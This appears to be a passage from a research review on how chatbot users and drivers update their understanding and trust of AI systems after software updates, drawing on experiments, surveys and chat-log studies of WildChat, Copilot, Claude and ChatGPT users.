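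But the notice did not give the group a shared or reliable account of where each model fails, so users had to guess at this boundary. It did make them aware of the change and helped most of them form an opinion about the models' level. The study can't show whether the notice improved anyone's accuracy, because every user received it and the researchers did not score the users' matches. The study included only ten enthusiasts, so the split in their preferences is also only a rough guide to what other users would choose.

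### Real changes and apparent ones

People notice a change much more easily when every mistake is obvious. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand. The number of mistakes per round fell from 9 to 6 to 3 for one group, rose from 3 to 6 to 9 for a second, and stayed at 6 for a third, so everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

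On average, participants' views of how the AI had changed followed the true direction. Their views differed by 1.37 standard deviations between rising and flat accuracy, but by only 0.50 between flat and falling accuracy. This matters for new releases because users who miss a decline rely too much on the model.

The task made a change about as easy to notice as possible. Anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face, participants had to mark each image as right or wrong, and mistakes tripled or fell by two-thirds within about 14 minutes. A chatbot user who checks every answer is in a similar position. A user who checks a few answers of varying difficulty is closer to the people searching for soldiers.

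Participants noticed the changes, but their trust did not detectably reflect them. At the end of the experiment, people whose AI had just got 90% of images right did not trust it significantly more than people whose AI had just got 70% right. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about trust only once, after all 90 images, when every group's AI had been equally accurate overall. Participants may have averaged everything they had seen. When a system keeps improving, averaging makes trust lag behind its current accuracy, so someone can notice an improvement and still trust the system too little.

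About half the participants also had to correct the boxes, and the researchers told them that the AI would learn from their corrections between rounds. These participants rated the AI as less accurate and trusted it less than the others did, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers suggest that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable. The corrections had no effect on the AI, but participants who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it was using their input correctly than those who saw no change, wrongly crediting a real improvement to their corrections.

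People can also perceive an improvement that may not exist. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot was personalised using summaries of earlier conversations, and another's using a survey about the user. The third group's chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next. All three groups rated the chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, by about 0.14 points on an 11-point scale, and the rate of increase did not differ detectably between them.

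The underlying model probably stayed the same for those five days. Akbulut and colleagues report no change, but they don't name the model or say that they kept it fixed. The improvement participants reported could also have other explanations. The topic changed every day, from describing an ideal relationship on the first to planning a difficult conversation on the last, and the chatbot may have been more helpful with the later topics. Participants may also have become better at asking for what they wanted. If so, they were right that they were getting more from the chatbot, and wrong only if they thought the chatbot itself had changed. A general tendency to give higher ratings as the week went on is less likely, because ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat.

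Users who report that a chatbot has improved since a release may be describing their own progress in using it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare these users with similar users who kept the old version.

### What a notice could contain

The human-AI interaction guidelines that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019 advise designers to notify users when an AI system's capabilities change. Mohanty and colleagues point out that the guidelines offer little help with what to tell users or how to present it. The diaries show why this matters, because ten people were told only that there was a new model and had to work out the rest for themselves.

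*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes a more detailed proposal, which is to give users an "update card" after each change. The card would list new performance figures and any changes in the model's biases and error boundary. In principle, it could help users keep track of both the model's level of performance and its error boundary. But the paper shares Bansal and colleagues' doubt that this is practical when updates are frequent, and adds that a general description doesn't explain why the new version answered a particular question differently. Sheng and Lu found no single signal that predicts new errors, which would make it hard for developers to list those errors on a card.

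According to *Update Opacity* (2026), redesigned interfaces and altered oversight procedures can leave users' mental models out of date, just as changes to the AI model can. A company that announces only new models would leave the other changes unexplained.

Current practice falls well short of an update card. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI companies on how well they document changes to the models they sell access to. On average, the companies earned 44% of the available points, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. All nine offer programmers names that identify particular versions, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. The scores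 mostly concern documents for programmers, so they probably overstate what an ordinary chatbot user sees.

A chatbot's behavior can change with little explanation to users. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned several chatbots over 30 days. Partway through, in September 2026, the French company Mistral moved the study's account to a new interface. The incognito mode had a new name, and a separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became about three times as long, and its average stated confidence in its judgments fell from 4.05 to 2.92. In its release notes, Mistral described the new interface but did not say which model was behind the new version of "Think".

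Most users would notice longer comments. To notice that the judgments had become more cautious, they would need to compare them with earlier answers to the same questions. The researchers had a record of those answers, but few users keep one.

### Showing people what an update does

Developers could show users the change instead of describing it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and a simple game in which an AI agent moves around a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The system then proposed an update by choosing the ready-made agent that best matched the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

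Three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board it had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A fourth group only read a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically.

The choice of board mattered most when the update was harmful, meaning that the new agent scored worse on average across 18 test boards. People who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% of those who saw the board they had corrected. The second group did worse than chance because the system had picked the new agent for matching their corrections, so it often did well on that board even if it did badly elsewhere. A chatbot user who tests a new version only on an old complaint runs a similar risk, because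 the developer may have fixed that complaint and broken something else.

People were not good judges of which demonstration helped them. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. Those who saw the board they had corrected agreed most strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent, but it showed this only for that board.

People who had seen the biggest differences also ended with the best agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the notice-only group. The notice-only result is weak evidence about the effect of notices, because people in that group could not reject an update. A fairer test would give them a notice and let them reject the update.

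It would also be hard to use this method on a chatbot. Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they knew the exact value of every ball and every step into lava. A developer doesn't know how much each user values each kind of answer, and would have to search an enormous range of possible requests. Even if the developer found the biggest difference, showing it would be a good way to teach users about one part of the error boundary, but a less reliable way to help them judge the model's overall level. For example, an update that gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the eighteenth is better on average, but the demonstration would show only the loss, and a sensible viewer might reject the update.

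### Displaying signals from inside the model

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tried to show users how a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a single conversation, as it happens. This differs from a new release, but it also requires people to revise an earlier belief. Their software read numerical signals inside a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and turned them into scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

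In a first session, 246 people read a chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits, talked to it for ten minutes and then rated it, all without seeing its trait scores. Typical errors were 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ratings were further from the scores than the predictions were. In a second session, one group again saw no scores, one saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and one saw a chart that changed after every message and highlighted the largest shift.

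The two groups with charts came closer to the average score for the conversation than the group without, by 0.36 standard deviations. The group with the changing chart came closer than the group with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. The charts helped mainly with a chatbot instructed to play any role the user proposed, and that chatbot's behaviour also shifted more. People without a chart became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot, while people with one did not.

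These results depend on treating the scores as correct. Karny and colleagues marked participants against the same signals that the charts displayed, so some of the improvement may come from reading the chart rather than understanding the chatbot. They reply that people had to combine many readings over ten minutes, which is more than copying. That is true of the changing chart, but the scores may also be wrong. One participant described a chatbot as very kind and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Its replies read as supportive, but its empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers treat this as a large error by the participant, but the score could be wrong instead. They had validated the scores on instructions designed to produce a set level of each trait, not against people's impressions of real replies.

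The fixed chart most resembles a release note because it describes the chatbot at the start and is never revised. One participant used it to guide their ratings and believed afterwards that the chatbot had matched its instructions very well. The chatbot had scored as strongly honest on 10 of 13 turns, but they rated it as mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had predicted before the conversation. Their error was 0.83 against the chatbot's average behaviour and 0.50 against its scores at the start, so their view lagged slightly behind the change. Another participant with the same kind of chart noticed that it no longer fitted the replies, trusted the replies instead, and ended up closer to the average scores.

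## Studies of drivers whose driver-assistance systems change

Cars were among the first consumer products whose automation changed after purchase, and a driver's mistaken belief about that automation can be fatal. But most researchers who study drivers' mental models follow people learning a system that stays the same. Only a few have tested what drivers understand after an update.

### Over-the-air updates

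Carmakers can change a car's software wirelessly through an *over-the-air update*. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, points out that drivers may need to revise their mental model whenever an update changes how the car steers, accelerates or brakes. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. A common one is adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver still steers. If an update adds lane centring, the car steers too, and the driver has to watch for moments when it steers wrongly.

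In October 2015, a wireless update from Tesla let suitably equipped Model S cars steer, change lanes and manage their speed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015), some owners immediately took their hands off the wheel to test the car's limits. These owners had noticed the update, but some may have thought the car could drive itself, while others may only have been curious.

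The following May, a Model S operating with automated control systems hit a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). A single crash can't show how well owners in general understood the new software, so researchers have turned to experiments.

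### How the first description shapes beliefs and trust

Beggiato and Krems published an influential experiment in 2013 on how drivers' beliefs develop. As *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control*, a companion paper, explains, they drew a matched sample of 51 drivers from 396 applicants. They gave three groups of 17 different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one warned of extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives the results:

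| Description | Beliefs after driving | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Mostly stayed accurate | Rose steadily |
| Problems left out | Moved towards those of the correctly informed group | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Extra problems added | Moved towards those of the correctly informed group | Started lower, then rose steadily |

Experience therefore helped drivers who expected no problems learn about the ones they encountered, and helped those who expected too many gradually stop expecting problems they never encountered.

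The second group's trust fell even as its beliefs became more accurate. One explanation is that drivers who have read that the system can't handle a certain situation can treat a failure there as a known exception, while drivers who haven't may take it as evidence against the whole system. Similarly, people in the betting game described earlier regained their ability to judge when the AI was right but continued to bet less.

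The drivers also did a visual task while driving, and Beggiato recorded how often they completed it, reasoning that drivers who expected trouble would pay less attention to the task. Correctly informed drivers paid less attention to it when a situation might exceed the system's abilities. Drivers whose description left out the problems did so only after experiencing each one, which might be too late on a real road.

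With 17 drivers per group and only three drives, the experiment can't show whether the lost trust would have returned after months of use. It also didn't test an update, since the cruise control never changed. Still, a carmaker's update announcement gives owners a first description of the new version, and these results suggest that leaving out the new version's faults would raise trust only briefly.

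Drivers can take a system's name as a description of what it does. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) reports a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five systems, including Autopilot and Traffic Jam Assist. Some names misled people about how attentive they needed to be. An update can change what a system does without changing its name, so a misleading name can remain through several versions.

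### Limits that drivers forget

Drivers can lose accurate beliefs about a system in the same way that the third group in Beggiato and Krems's experiment stopped believing in problems that didn't exist. In a second study, Beggiato had 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive a test car along the same route ten times within two months. The manual gave them correct information about the system's limits, but they tended to forget the limits they didn't encounter while driving.

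The drivers' trust in the system gave them no reason to look up its limits again. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review that covers this study, describes trust as rising steeply after the first drive, levelling off after the fifth and never falling substantially. By the end of the fifth drive, the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours.

Learning and trust both followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. If a driver makes 100 small errors on the first drive and 80 on the second, the law predicts 64 on the fourth and 51 on the eighth. Errors fall by 20 between the first and second drives, but by only 13 between the fourth and eighth. Most learning therefore happens early, and a driver who seems to have finished learning may have learned only the situations that come up often.

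A driver who never encounters one of their system's limits has the same experience as a driver whose system doesn't have that limit. Repeating the same route probably strengthened this effect, because a limit that didn't appear on the first drive was unlikely to appear on the tenth. Ordinary driving is more varied, but some failures may still be too rare for most drivers to encounter.

Suppose a system mishandles some situation on one trip in 1,000, and each driver uses it on 500 trips a year. About 61% of drivers would get through a year without seeing the failure. If the carmaker updated the software every two months, about 92% would reach the next update without seeing the failure. Across a fleet of 100,000 cars, it would occur about 8,300 times in those two months. The carmaker could know the problem well while most of its customers had never seen it.

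Deliberately exposing drivers to a system's limits can help them understand it. In a simulator study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers used adaptive cruise control over four sessions. One group encountered only routine situations that the system couldn't handle, while the other also encountered rare ones. *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* (Goldin, 2023) reports that understanding improved with experience and that the group exposed to rare situations understood the system better. This supports the idea that people learn a system's limits by encountering them, though drivers on the road might go years without encountering situations that a simulator can present in an afternoon.

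AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) found that new owners' knowledge of adaptive cruise control improved somewhat over six months, ending up above that of drivers with minimal training but below that of highly trained drivers. Beggiato recommends periodically reminding drivers of the system's limits, perhaps on the car's screen. Those reminders would have to change after an update, or drivers would keep believing in limits the carmaker had already fixed.

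### Drivers tested after an update

The most direct evidence on updates comes from a simulator study by Mason, Gaspar and colleagues (2023). In it, 96 drivers used adaptive cruise control and then received a simulated over-the-air update that added either pedestrian detection or a traffic-jam feature. *Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), a literature review for the Minnesota Department of Transportation, summarises the study.

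Drivers who experienced pedestrian detection were more confident that they understood it, and drivers who experienced the traffic-jam feature understood it better. But drivers' confidence did not correlate with their understanding of either feature. Someone who feels sure about an update is therefore not necessarily safer than someone who feels unsure, and the people who most need to read the instructions may see no reason to.

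Kim, one of the researchers, reports the same pattern in a dissertation. Drivers who had experienced a collision-warning system were more confident about it but didn't understand it better, while those who had experienced a driving-control system understood it better but weren't necessarily more confident. The dissertation probably draws on largely the same data, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The difference may be because drivers can watch a driving-control system work for most of a trip, while a collision-warning system may do nothing until an emergency. Uneventful driving could therefore make people feel familiar with a collision-warning system they have rarely seen act.

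MnDOT's review also quotes the University of Iowa's account of the project, which Toyota's safety research centre sponsored. When drivers received no training, the more complicated update, which changed their role, left larger gaps in their understanding than the addition of automatic braking did. The researchers then wrote educational material about these gaps, including an explanation of what the driver was still responsible for. The material helped with the complicated update, but it may have made drivers less confident in their understanding of automatic braking. That could be a loss if they had understood the feature, or a useful correction if they hadn't.

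Kim also studied what drivers carried over from a familiar system to a new one. Features the two systems shared helped drivers understand the new one, and inconsistencies made it harder to understand. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' results with compatible and incompatible updates. But Kim measured understanding instead of earnings or crashes, so the dissertation can't show how dangerous an inconsistent update would be on the road.

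Both updates in the 96-driver study added a feature, so the study did not test what happens when an update makes the car worse at something it used to do well. Old habits are most dangerous after that kind of change. The participants also knew they were in a study and had not built up years of habits with that particular car.

Researchers have published very few measurements of owners' knowledge before and after a real update, and updates themselves make this research harder. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for at least six months. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because new interviews were adding little and partly because new software would have left participants describing different versions of the system. Keeping everyone on the same version makes interviews easier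 to compare, but it removes the change that a study of updates needs.

Other evidence comes from owners' memories. In interviews for *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), one Tesla driver said they had distrusted the car because it often chose the wrong lane, but began to trust it after an update made it ask for confirmation before changing lanes. Another described a series of upgrades that each took some getting used to. The update let the first driver check the car's decisions, so an update can help users even if those decisions are no better. But an interview can't show whether either driver's new level of trust was justified.

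Endsley (2017), in *Autonomous driving systems*, kept a record while driving a Tesla Model S for six months and found problems with driver training, the development of a mental model, and mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about which functions are active. Endsley specializes in how people keep track of automated systems, so these problems weren't confined to careless drivers. But the study had only one driver, so it can't separate the effects of any changes in the software from those of six months' practice.

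### What owners know about their cars

Some drivers even have trouble telling whether their car has a feature at all. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, studied how drivers form beliefs about which assistance systems their car has. A single update can change which systems those are.

Large surveys confirm that drivers' confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge. MnDOT's review describes a survey of 2,528 US road users, whose answers formed four groups with strong or weak understanding and high or low confidence. Both confident groups, including the one with weak understanding, reported more trust in adaptive cruise control and lane keeping and were more likely to own them. In a separate survey of 634 drivers, those who considered themselves technically sophisticated tended to know less and be more confident, while those who said they adopted new technology quickly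 tended to know more. Someone who sounds like an expert may therefore give bad advice about an update.

Dikmen (2017) surveyed Tesla drivers, who reported high and rising trust. They made little use of the manual, but most checked several sources when an update arrived. Tesla owners may be unusually well informed about releases, because their online communities often discuss new software. Drivers who read about an update may still not know where the new version fails, and their trust could have risen because the software improved, because they had more practice, or because they forgot the system's limits.

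The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found that drivers had a limited, uncertain understanding of what these systems could do and of their own responsibilities, and tended to overestimate the systems. Researchers have paid less attention to the newest features. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 287 users in China for *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, noted that functions other than those two had rarely been studied. None of these surveys can show whether drivers had fallen behind an update or had never understood the original system.

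### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chatbot users, like drivers, can forget about limits they haven't run into. Someone who has read that a chatbot sometimes invents legal cases, but has used it for months without catching an invented one, may stop checking. A new version that invents cases less often would give the user even fewer reminders that it still happens. Both chatbots and driver-assistance systems can change without users being told, and participants in the photo-search experiment couldn't reliably tell when their model had changed.

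However, drivers usually get clearer feedback than chatbot users. If adaptive cruise control doesn't slow for a stopped car, the driver will have to brake or will hit it. Chatbot users often get no such signal, so they may remain unaware even of limits they have already met. But they can test a suspected weakness safely, while a driver can't responsibly drive at another vehicle to see whether the car will stop.

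Adaptive cruise control also has a narrow function, so a manual can list the main situations it can't handle. Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's study who received a correct description of this kind benefited from it. No developer can write an equally complete list for a chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject. Warnings about a few known failures could still help, but users might wrongly assume that anything not listed was safe.

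Cars also undergo safety investigations, which can reveal problems that few individual drivers would encounter. NHTSA's *Investigation PE 16-007* (2017), which the US road safety regulator opened seven weeks after the Williston crash, covered Autopilot and automatic emergency braking in 43,781 Teslas. A chatbot's wrong answer seldom leaves physical evidence for investigators to examine, so the public is less likely to learn from another user's mistake.

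## Chat logs of users before and after new models arrive

Updates are easier to study in chatbots than in cars, because a chatbot service stores every request with its date and the model that answered. Researchers can compare one person's behaviour before and after a release, even if nobody planned a study at the time.

### What logs record and what they leave out

Chat logs show which tasks people bring to a chatbot, how they word their requests and how often they return, but not what they expect. Two people can make the same request for a summary even if one trusts the result completely and the other checks every line.

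For its June report on how people use the chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their sessions. People who more often handed Claude whole tasks also said that AI could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic leaves open whether people delegate because they think AI is capable or come to think so by delegating and seeing the results.

Use is also weak evidence of belief. Survey respondents generally thought AI could do more of their work than Anthropic had seen people in their occupation use Claude for. Part of the gap arises because the survey reached heavier users and because nobody does every task in an occupation. But people may also think a chatbot could do a task and still prefer to do it themselves. Their beliefs may therefore change after a release even if their use doesn't, and a change in use may have another cause, such as a new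 job.

### How quickly people settle on a way of asking

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) covers about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face.

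To study how people ask separately from what they ask for, the researchers looked only at the first message of each session, before the chatbot's replies could influence the wording. They used a dataset that splits these messages into parts. Suppose someone types "Could you please summarise this in 60 words?" and pastes in an article. The request is a 60-word summary, the article is context, and "Could you please" is the wording. If the same person later types "Could you please fix this code?", they are making a new request with the same wording.

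A language model then turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that the researchers could calculate the distance between any two pieces *a* and *b*:

*d* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Identical texts have a distance of 0. The researchers counted a wording as a new kind if it was more than 0.125 away from every kind that person had used before, and did the same for requests. For the 2,032 people who used the service longest, they found that the average number of kinds after *i* sessions closely followed two curves:

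requests = 0.645*i* + 0.898

wordings = 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

| Sessions so far | Kinds of request | Kinds of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People kept bringing new tasks but soon almost stopped trying new wordings. Zhu and colleagues describe wording as settling within three to five sessions, but according to the second curve, a person still tries a new wording about once every six sessions after the fifth session, and about once every 21 after the twentieth.

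The wording curve alone doesn't prove that anyone's habits changed. Someone who always had three ways of asking and picked among them at random would also use most of them in the first few sessions. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions. Neighbouring sessions became more alike over time in the real order but hardly did in the shuffled order, so people were becoming more repetitive.

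The users' wordings did not become more alike. The average distance between different people's wordings stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one person's neighbouring sessions. If people learned the same best way to ask through practice, their wordings should have converged.

Users often kept their early wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the early sessions themselves, but polite people would write "please" both early and late, whatever happened in those sessions. The regression allows each person a different general tendency to use a word. However, whether someone used the word early is also fixed for each person, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

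People who always phrase their requests the same way can underestimate a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues note that chatbots give a plausible answer to almost any wording, so a user who gets a mediocre summary may decide that the AI can't do better. Habitual wording can also stop working when the model changes, as some users complained in 2025 when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Still, people may keep a wording because it works well enough and saves effort. People in the image experiment described earlier did change their prompts, but they could win a bonus.

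### The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

WildChat offered only GPT-3.5 at first, then added GPT-4 in October 2023 through a separate interface with the same design. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three sessions with each model. They compared each person's last GPT-3.5 sessions with their first GPT-4 sessions, using up to five of each.

Users' wording varied little across the last GPT-3.5 sessions, with distances clustered near zero. Distances between that wording and the wording people used with GPT-4 were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, about as large as those between a typical new user's first sessions. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.000002). The researchers conclude that a new model may lead people to start exploring again.

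The comparison doesn't quite measure exploration, which would be encouraging because it would mean that users treat a new model as something they have to learn. If someone always wrote full, polite sentences to GPT-3.5 and then always wrote bare commands to GPT-4, the distance between the two sets of sessions would be large, even though this person had moved straight from one fixed habit to another. Evidence of exploration would have to come from the distances among the GPT-4 sessions.

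The two comparisons also span different stretches of time. Two sessions picked at random from a run of five consecutive sessions are on average two places apart. A session from one run and a session from the next are on average five places apart, and weeks may separate the runs. People often do similar tasks in bursts, and their wording depends partly on the task. In the same study, people's requests for emotional support differed from their other requests nearly twice as much as randomly chosen groups of sessions did. Someone who translates five letters on Monday and debugs five programs the week after could therefore produce the same pattern without changing models. A better baseline would make the same comparison at an arbitrary date for people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

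These users chose to switch to GPT-4. Someone who wants to try a new model may also want to try new wordings, and others may have switched because they had a task that GPT-3.5 couldn't do. For reasons like these, Zhu and colleagues make no causal claims.

The separate entrances also gave users a clear sign that they had switched models. The test therefore shows what people do when they know they have a new model, but not how they respond to a silent update. WildChat records no feedback, so the test also can't show whether the new wordings worked any better.

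### Six months of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. To follow people from the start, they left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

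On average, individual users changed little. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%, and the share of tasks completed rose by 0 to 2%. Changes across the whole population of users were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users about ten times as large. From their earliest conversations, heavy users wrote longer sentences and brought more complex tasks, so most of the difference can't have come from practice.

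People also narrowed what they used Copilot for. Between the first and last quarters, the number of different purposes and subjects per person fell by roughly 10 to 30%. People may have learned how Copilot was useful to them. It could also be the hot stove effect, where people stop trying the kinds of task that went badly early on.

The completion figures are weak evidence about success. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each task was complete, and Hicke and Tomlinson checked its judgments on 300 WildChat conversations. They agreed with each other on 62%, while the model agreed with one researcher on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample deliberately overrepresented conversations that the model had marked as incomplete, which are rare in practice. Across all WildChat conversations, the researchers estimate agreement of 72% and 81%.

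Many of the disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi". Of 98 conversations that the model had marked as not completed, one researcher judged 77 to be complete. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion mainly as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task. The small change in completion is weak evidence of whether people got better at getting what they wanted.

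The average could also change little even if individual users changed a lot, for example if half of them lengthened their sentences by 20% and the other half shortened theirs by 20%. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that different users may have changed in different directions. They also didn't match users' histories to particular model releases. The steady habits they found may mean that users ignored improvements in Copilot, or that there was little to notice.

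### How a population can seem to learn while its members don't

New users can change a population's average even if existing users hardly change. In this hypothetical case, early users and newcomers write equal numbers of messages in September:

| | Average sentence in April | Average sentence in September |
|---|---|---|
| Early users | 10.0 words | 10.8 words |
| Newcomers | None yet | 14.0 words |
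| Everyone | 10.0 words | 12.4 words |

The overall average rises by 24%, three times the 8% rise among early users. In general, if nobody leaves,

change in the average = (1 − *s*)*w* + *sg*

where *s* is the share of messages that newcomers write, *w* is the change among existing users, and *g* is the difference between newcomers and the original average. Here *s* is 0.5, *w* is 0.8 words and *g* is 4 words, so newcomers account for 2.0 of the 2.4 extra words.

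Hicke and Tomlinson found evidence of this process in Copilot. They looked at people who were active on only one to four days, and so had little time to learn, and grouped them by start date. Those who started later already behaved more like the later population.

Without that check, the overall figures would look like users learning that Copilot could write. Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The change seems to have come from new users who already wanted Copilot to write. They may have learned that it could from friends, the news or another chatbot, in which case society's beliefs were advancing even though most existing users kept their habits. Iterative deployment could then work partly by bringing in new users with more up-to-date expectations, which wouldn't help the people who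 formed theirs on an earlier version.

An influx of new users can also make it look as if existing users have forgotten what they learned. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared conversations on the Claude website in November 2025 and February 2026. The years of schooling needed to understand the average user's messages fell from 12.2 to 11.9. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, partly because more casual users had signed up. Programmers had also been moving their work to other Anthropic products, which removed some complex requests from the website.

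One way to exclude newcomers is to follow a cohort, meaning people who signed up in the same period. In a summary of its own ChatGPT study, OpenAI reports that cohorts become more active over time and attributes this to better models and newly discovered uses. New users can't explain that growth, but a few cohort members using ChatGPT much more could. OpenAI's two explanations are also hard to separate, because the models improve while users gain experience.

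### WildChat's unusual users

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its users were far from typical. WildChat users resembled heavy Copilot users more than light ones in the purposes and subjects of their conversations. Even among the least active WildChat users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% for the least active Copilot users.

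The resemblance is only in what people asked for, since nearly 95% of WildChat users held just one conversation there, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Hicke and Tomlinson think that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, attracted unusually proficient people. Such people may well respond to a new model more readily than others do.

The 246 people in the GPT-4 comparison were an even more select group, because they had used the site long enough to try both models. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose early wordings varied more tended to stay longer. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance among a person's first four sessions went with about 5.6% more days of use. Those who stayed therefore probably included a larger share of experimenters than those who left.

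WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so two colleagues who share an office connection can look like one user. If one used GPT-3.5 and the other later tried GPT-4, the log would show a single person whose wording changed along with the model. Hicke and Tomlinson interpret their own results about individual WildChat users cautiously for this reason, and the same caution applies to the 246.

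### Experienced Claude users

*Learning curves* also compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from one week in February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. Experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 points after it also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

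Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but it acknowledges two other possible explanations. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, as heavy Copilot users seem to have been, or people who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed 60% of the time and half 80%, for an average of 70%. If 30 people from the weaker half leave, the average among the rest is about 74%, 4 points higher than in a similar group of newcomers, even though nobody has improved.

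These results are some evidence against the view that habits from older models do users serious harm. The experienced users had all joined before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, about three months before the sample. If the view were right, we might expect them to do worse than newcomers on the same tasks, but they did slightly better. Their greater skill could still be hiding some harm from old habits. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people through a release.

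Paying users can choose between Claude models, so their choices are some evidence of what they believe about each one. They used Opus, the most capable class of model in the report, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. This suggests that some people match the model to the task, but Opus also uses up a customer's allowance faster, and students may be more careful with theirs.

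### ChatGPT histories that span a major release

Karnam and colleagues studied the same people's conversations before and after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They asked 300 ChatGPT users to request copies of their own data under European privacy law and donate them. The donated histories contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Users had most of these conversations before they knew of the study, so it can't have influenced what they wrote in them.

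After the release, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. ChatGPT also began to make more suggestions, which could explain much of the rise without any growth in trust. Over the whole period, people followed about 43% of suggestions. At a constant 43%, they would have followed a suggestion in 11% of conversations if one in four contained a single suggestion, and in 43% if every conversation did. Karnam and colleagues also counted answering ChatGPT's clarifying questions as following a suggestion.

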